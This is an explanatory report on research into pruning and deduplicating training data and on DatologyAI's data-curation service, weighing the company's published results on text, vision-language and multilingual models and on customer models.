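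*SemDeDup* (2023), by Amro Abbas, Kushal Tirumala, Dániel Simig, Ganguli and Morcos, presents a method for removing the duplicates. The method embeds every item with an existing model, sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares items only within a cluster. If the similarity of two items exceeds a set threshold, it removes one. Using 10,000 clusters of equal size cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 10,000. On a set of 440 million captioned web images, the team removed half the data with little loss of performance, which roughly halved the training time. The gains were smaller on C4, a collection of web text that others had already partly cleaned.

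For language models, *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) combined this with the cluster measure from 2022. The team removed semantic duplicates, clustered the remaining documents again, and discarded those closest to the cluster centres. They had to cluster again because large groups of near-identical pages form their own clusters and distort the distances. With a model of 6.7 billion weights, the method raised average accuracy on 16 language tasks by up to 2% and saved about 20% of training compute, which is useful but far less than exponential scaling would save. Repeating well-chosen documents also worked better than training on new random ones, while repeating random documents worked worse.

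*Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters* (2024), by Abbas, Evgenia Rusak, Tirumala, Wieland Brendel, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Morcos, turned the point about elephants and dogs into a rule. The team treated each cluster as a concept and kept more examples from clusters that were spread out and far from neighbouring clusters. A CLIP model trained this way beat one trained on the full image collection by 1.1 points on ImageNet, with 27.7% of the data and compute. This is the strongest result of the three follow-ups, but the pipeline also removed duplicates and badly matched captions, so the concept rule accounts for only part of the gain.

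### When pruning makes things worse

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, directly challenged the 2022 paper. They studied methods that score each example and keep the top ones, and they count the method of Sorscher and his co-authors among these. Earlier tests had found that most such methods do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is the range where pruning is supposed to beat the power law.

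Their explanation is that scoring changes the distribution of the data. A model trained only on hard cases learns the best weights for those, which may not be the best for ordinary examples. If so, collecting more data doesn't help, because the selected set, unlike a random sample, stays skewed however large it gets. They proved this for a broad class of methods and suggested reserving part of the budget, 10% in one example, for randomly chosen data to correct the skew. They added that this fix would not always beat random selection or the scaling laws.

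The two theories can both be right because they assume different things. In the teacher-student model, every label is correct and the student can copy the teacher exactly, so the teacher's rule fits any subset of the data, however skewed. Real datasets contain wrong labels and ambiguous cases, which tend to score as "hard", and real models never fit perfectly. The objection is therefore strongest against aggressive pruning by difficulty alone, and weaker against removing duplicates or discarding 20% of ImageNet.

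In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found a different limit. Filtered data eventually becomes less useful than unfiltered data if the model sees the same examples too many times. They trained CLIP models on a pool of 128 million captioned images and on the 10% whose captions best matched them. After 128 million samples, the models trained on filtered data were 7.5% ahead in average accuracy over 18 tasks, but past 450 million samples, the models trained on the whole pool were ahead. By then, the model had seen each filtered image more than 30 times. The team modelled the value of an example as halving after a certain number of repetitions.

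The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget. Keeping the top 10–20% of images worked best in the shortest runs, and 40% in the longest. Goyal and his co-authors noted that the crossover might come later with a larger pool. Their result partly fits the 2022 theory, in which the best fraction to keep also varies. But Sorscher and his co-authors tied that fraction to the amount of data available, and said much less about how long the model would train on it.

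### Data pruning in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to avoid the skew by scoring examples jointly. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization*, point out that two identical hard examples both get high scores, although the second adds nothing. Their method picks the set that maximizes

(sum of the individual scores) − α × (sum of the similarities between chosen examples)

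and its label-free version takes the individual scores from the 2022 cluster measure. They report gains of about 2% over earlier methods in image classification when keeping 10% of the data, and about 5.5% in fine-tuning language models on 5% of it.

Semantic deduplication is now fairly common, though engineers still argue about the details. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes applying SemDeDup's approach to video, which removed about 30% of the training data. *CuraWeb* (2026) argues that the usual fixed similarity threshold deletes useful technical documents that fall near it, and replaces the threshold with a weighted vote.

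The most serious recent challenge concerns filtering as a whole. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. The filtered versions mostly worked better for small models, but the raw sample worked better than all five for models with at least 330 million weights after enough training. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved the larger models. Morcos had told Infinite Curiosity Pod that it takes many good examples to offset one bad one. The researchers expect that to hold for false statements, but they found that junk text does little harm to large models.

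The researchers project that the full 240-trillion-token archive would overtake one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This projection extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. With less compute than that, they still expect filtering to matter, so the result does little to weaken the case for a company whose customers are short of compute. It does count against the idea that low-quality data is harmful in itself.

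DatologyAI does not seem to have replied publicly. Morcos had raised a similar worry with Latent Space in 2025, wondering whether human-guided curation was "falling prey to the bitter lesson again". His answer was to automate the curation. He cited a study in which students who had spent two years on data filtering could not predict better than chance which documents their own system would keep. This is a good argument against choosing data by hand, but it doesn't address whether an automatic filter would still help a model with almost unlimited compute. Mohri and colleagues tested only publicly available filters, and left out synthetic data, source weighting and the order in which a model sees its data.

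## What has DatologyAI built, and how strong is the evidence for it?

DatologyAI sells data curation as a service. A customer that wants to train its own model brings a large collection of text, images or other data, which the company turns into a training set. The company doesn't supply new data. In his 2026 talk, Morcos compared it to an oil refinery.

### Founders and money

Early in 2023, the venture capital firm Amplify Partners was looking for researchers who worked on training data, because many companies had told it they wanted to train or adapt their own models but couldn't find the right dataset. According to Amplify Partners' *Our Investment in Datology*, Jonathan Frankle introduced the firm to Morcos that April, and DatologyAI grew out of that introduction. Frankle, who had co-proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, was then chief scientist of MosaicML, a company that helped others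 train models, and the idea under discussion was to build a "Mosaic for data".

Morcos recruited Leavitt, his collaborator at FAIR, who had since become head of data research at MosaicML. The third founder, Bogdan Gaza, had built language and search infrastructure at Twitter and founded a startup called Moonsense. His experience building systems that process a lot of data complemented Morcos and Leavitt's knowledge of how to study it. At first, he said he didn't want to co-found another company so soon and offered only to share his experience, but he joined after a few meetings.

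The founders raised $11.65 million in September 2023 in a seed round led by Amplify. DatologyAI listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean, three of the best-known people in AI, among the individual backers, along with Frankle. The company announced the round in February 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). This backing shows that well-informed people trusted the founders, but it is little evidence of the product's quality, and only a small group of customers was using the product at the time. Felicis Ventures led a $46 million Series A in May 2024. Morcos's announcement, *DatologyAI raises $46M Series A*, also lists Amazon's Alexa Fund and M12, Microsoft's venture fund, as investors.

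### Clean, curate, create, compose

Morcos now describes the company's method as four stages:

1. Clean. Simple rules remove useless documents, such as those only ten characters long. The company also keeps benchmark questions out of the training data by removing any text that shares even a fairly short run of words with one.
2. Curate. Classifiers rate the quality of each document and sort documents by topic. The company then reduces redundancy, balances the topics, and shows the model good and relevant documents more often than poor ones.
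3. Create. The curated set is usually too small by now, so a language model rewrites the best documents in new formats.
4. Compose. The company decides how much of each source to use and in what order. Large models typically train in at least three phases, each with its own mixture of data.

The pruning that Morcos studied at FAIR belongs to the second stage. The definition of good data at that stage depends on the customer, because a legal model needs different documents from a medical one. The whole process runs on the customer's computers or private cloud, so confidential data can stay there.

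### Rewriting a document

The third stage is called synthetic rephrasing. Morcos's example is a document about a corporate takeover. Suppose it reports that one company bought another for $2 billion after a first offer had failed. A language model receives the document and one of hundreds of templates, such as an instruction to write true-or-false questions. It might produce the statement "The first offer succeeded" with the answer "false". Another template could turn the same document into a lesson or a conversation. Training the new model on the same facts in several forms should make it less dependent on any one wording.

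The main alternative is to have a large model write textbooks and stories from scratch. This risks model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output inherit their errors and lose variety. Morcos argues that rephrasing avoids this because all the information comes from the original document. The rewriting model only has to convert the text accurately, which is much easier than knowing about takeovers itself, so the new model can end up better than the one that did the rewriting.

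*BeyondWeb* (2025), the company's paper on its rephrasing system, gives this argument some support. In its experiments, better rewriting models did not reliably produce better training data, as they should have if they were supplying the knowledge. Models larger than 3 billion weights brought little further benefit. Simple summaries of web pages also worked as well as Cosmopedia, a public collection of model-generated textbooks, blog posts and stories. A good part of the benefit of rephrasing therefore seems to come from packing more information into each word.

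But Morcos went too far in saying that rephrasing leaves no issue with model collapse. A rewriting model can still introduce mistakes and make everything sound alike. The company's own researchers found that they needed varied rewriting strategies to keep improving a model over trillions of tokens, so sameness is a problem even when the facts come from people. Rewriting good documents also helped more than rewriting poor ones.

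### Faster training on text

For the main *BeyondWeb* experiment, the researchers trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and tested them on 14 benchmarks, mostly of reading, science and common sense. Models of the same size differed only in their training data. The baselines included RedPajama, a web dataset with very little curation, and Nemotron-Synth, the researchers' name for the best synthetic part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset. In the comparisons between synthetic datasets, 40% of the training text was synthetic and the rest was a random sample of RedPajama.

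After 180 billion tokens, the largest model averaged 56.6% with RedPajama, 61.1% with Nemotron-Synth and 63.7% with BeyondWeb. The BeyondWeb model matched RedPajama's final score after only 23.2 billion tokens, the basis for the company's claim of 7.7 times faster training. It matched Nemotron-Synth's final score after 66.2 billion tokens, a speed-up of 2.7 times.

A gain of seven percentage points and a speed-up of 7.7 times are two measures of the same result. The speed-up looks much larger because, under a scaling law, even a small improvement takes a lot more data. The BeyondWeb model itself needed nearly eight times as many tokens to go from about 56.6% to 63.7%.

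The speed-up of 2.7 times is probably the better guide to what a customer gains, because Nemotron-Synth is public and the customer could use it instead. That figure covers only training tokens, not the compute used for rewriting, although a customer can reuse the rewritten data to train several models. Some of the other baselines were at a disadvantage. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so training the 1-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens would have repeated it about 15 times. Another baseline used an earlier rephrasing method on ordinary RedPajama pages, while BeyondWeb started from a carefully selected part of a better dataset. BeyondWeb's lead over that method therefore reflects its choice of documents as well as its rewriting.

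BeyondWeb's advantage held across model sizes. It beat RedPajama by 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 points at 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and Nemotron-Synth by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The researchers see a promising trend, but the smallest model trained for more than five times as long as the others, so differences between the three results can't be attributed to size alone. Still, the results show no sign that the benefit disappears in this range.

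### Models that read images

The company's most striking result is in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), its researchers started with about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection. They removed duplicates, filtered and rebalanced the examples, and added synthetic ones. Then they trained identical models on the original and the curated data, using 25 billion tokens for each. Curation raised average accuracy across 20 public benchmarks by 13.0 points for models with 1 billion weights, 11.7 for 2 billion and 14.0 for 4 billion.

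The comparison is well designed. The researchers removed test material from both datasets and repeated the training with different random seeds, and the gain is far larger than the variation between runs. They also separated the 11 benchmarks whose formats had influenced the curation from the 9 whose formats had not. At 2 billion weights, the average gain was 15.4 points on the first group and 7.2 on the second, and scores rose on all 9 benchmarks in the second group.

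The gains were very uneven, though. Four of the 20 benchmarks test whether a model can point to the right object in an image. The company's figures imply that these rose by about 34 points on average, which accounts for more than half of the overall gain at 2 billion weights. The other 16 benchmarks rose by about 6 points on average. The researchers checked that the improvement in pointing was not an artefact of scoring, so it would be valuable to a customer who needs that ability. Someone who wants a model to read documents should expect a gain of much less than 14 points.

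Morcos also compares the 4-billion-weight model with Qwen 3.5, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says DatologyAI's model comes within about a percentage point of Qwen 3.5 while using 145 times less training compute. This comparison is much harder to interpret, because DatologyAI built its model on Qwen3, an earlier language model that Alibaba had already trained using a great deal of compute. The 25 billion tokens cover only teaching that model to handle images. If both totals included the training of the underlying language model, the ratio would be far smaller.

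The company points out that its rivals' models had also gone through post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reward correct answers, while its own models had not. That makes the result more impressive. But MAmmoTH-VL consists largely of instruction data, including long worked answers, so the company's models had already been trained to do much of what the benchmarks test.

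Curation also made the answers shorter. The 4-billion-weight model needed 3.3 times less compute per response than Qwen3-VL-4B, another Alibaba model. For a company that answers millions of questions a day, this saving could matter more than the cost of training.

### Thirteen languages

Developers have often found that adding languages to a model makes it worse at each of them. In *UberWeb* (2026), DatologyAI's researchers argue that poor data causes much of this problem. The usual explanation is that the languages compete for limited space in the model. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half English and half one other language, repeating this for 13 languages.

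Curating only the English half improved results in the other language in 12 of the 13 cases, by 3.9% on average. Curating both halves raised the improvement to 16.9%. These are relative gains, so a model that scored 40% before would score about 41.6% with only the English half curated and 46.8% with both. Better data in the other language also improved English results by 1.2%. The baselines here were stronger than RedPajama because other researchers had already curated them heavily. The experiment measures how much DatologyAI improves on good public curation, and it is some of the best evidence for the company's method.

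The researchers then trained larger models on a trillion tokens, of which less than 8% were in languages other than English. They report that these models matched or beat strong public ones with 4 to 10 times less training compute. In one comparison, their model with 3 billion weights beat a Liquid AI model with 1.2 billion weights that was trained on 28 trillion tokens with about ten times the compute.

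Part of that saving is unrelated to data. Developers train small models for a very long time because small models are cheaper to run afterwards, even though this is an inefficient way to reach a given accuracy. DatologyAI compared only training costs, and its own model would cost more to run.

### What customers have built

Thomson Reuters, which owns a large collection of legal text, worked with DatologyAI on a legal model. They trained an existing open model on 100 billion more tokens, less than 1% of the amount used in its earlier training. Most of this was general text, to preserve the model's existing abilities, and the rest was legal. According to Morcos, its score on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, rose by about five points, and its general abilities also improved. Thomson Reuters then applied its usual post-training, which produced a gain almost three times as large as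 when it started from the standard version of the model.

The second result, if it holds up, is the more useful one because it suggests that companies lose a lot by treating the stages of training separately. But Morcos didn't describe a run with 100 billion tokens of uncurated legal and general text. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from curation and how much came from training on more legal text.

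The largest test so far is Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI. It has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens. Morcos says DatologyAI curated all of them from public datasets, without help from closed models such as Claude. He describes Trinity Large as competitive with the best open models, and says Arcee spent less than $20 million, including salaries, on this and several other models combined. Arcee had never trained a model before it began working with DatologyAI in mid-2025.

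Morcos also concludes from it that a customer could test a dataset cheaply before committing to an expensive run. On a multilingual benchmark, a line through the results of DatologyAI's two smaller models passes almost exactly through the result for Trinity Large, which used about 50 times the compute. Such a test would be very valuable, but the evidence includes only one large model, and its design differs from that of the two small ones.

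*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arcee and its partner Prime Intellect built the model, and DatologyAI's team is among its authors. Anyone can download the weights and test them, so outsiders can check how good the model is. But they can't tell from these tests how much the data contributed, because Arcee also used a new way of dividing work inside the model and a training algorithm called Muon, which helps the model learn more from each example than the usual algorithm does. Separating these effects would take a second run on different data, which is unlikely because someone would have to pay for training on another 17 trillion tokens.

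### Why the multipliers can't be ranked

The company's figures for how much curation helps, 145 times for image models and 7.7 times for text models, can't be compared directly because the tests behind them are too different.

| Result | Compared with | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 times faster on text | Same model trained on RedPajama | Training data |
| 2.7 times faster on text | Same model trained with Nemotron-Synth | Training data |
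| 14 points higher on images | Same model trained on the original examples | Training data |
| 145 times less compute on images | Qwen 3.5 | Data, design, training method and how much earlier training counts |
| 4 to 10 times less compute on 13 languages | Other developers' models | Data, design, training method and often model size |
| 5 points higher on legal tasks | Same model before further training | Data and amount of training |

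Only the first three results isolate the effect of data, and even their size depends on how bad the original data was. A company that starts with a messy collection will see a larger gain than one that starts with a good public dataset. The comparisons with other developers show whether customers can get a competitive model on a small budget, which also matters to them, but can't show that curation is the reason.

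DatologyAI ran nearly all of these tests itself. It publishes its baselines, model sizes and benchmarks in reasonable detail, but describes its curation only in outline. Morcos explains that data is so important to building a model that anyone who knows how to curate it has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Although this is normal for a company, it means outsiders can reproduce the baselines but not the curated datasets. A substantial benefit from curation is well supported, since it appears in controlled experiments on text, images and many languages, but its size for any particular customer is much less certain.

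### Who should train models

Morcos thinks many more organisations should train their own models. He told an audience in 2026 that "there's no one golden data set to rule them all", because a dataset can only be good for particular tasks. A large laboratory's general model is therefore unlikely to be the best choice for a narrow job. He told Latent Space that companies should "train smaller". A small specialised model costs less to run, and over a model's life the running costs can exceed the cost of training. He estimates that a very capable model for a narrow field costs between the high six figures and a million dollars.

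He also worries about relying on other companies' models. In mid-2026 he said that prices for H100s, a widely used AI chip, had risen about 40% from their low at the end of 2025. He thought that large laboratories might start limiting outside access to their best models because they didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. DatologyAI makes its money when organisations train their own models, so he has a financial interest in this argument. It is still reasonable for a company with valuable private data and a task that it repeats millions of times. It is weaker for a company that needs a model for many different tasks, or whose small model will fall behind the next general one within months.

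Morcos also says that he doesn't want a future in which only developed countries can use AI effectively, and that the internet gives a very biased picture of the world. The company's multilingual results are encouraging because most of the languages needed at most 6 billion tokens each. But better English data helps most in languages that resemble English. Bengali, which had the fewest documents of the 13 languages, was the only one that gained nothing from it. Speakers of such languages depend on someone building a curation process specifically for their language.
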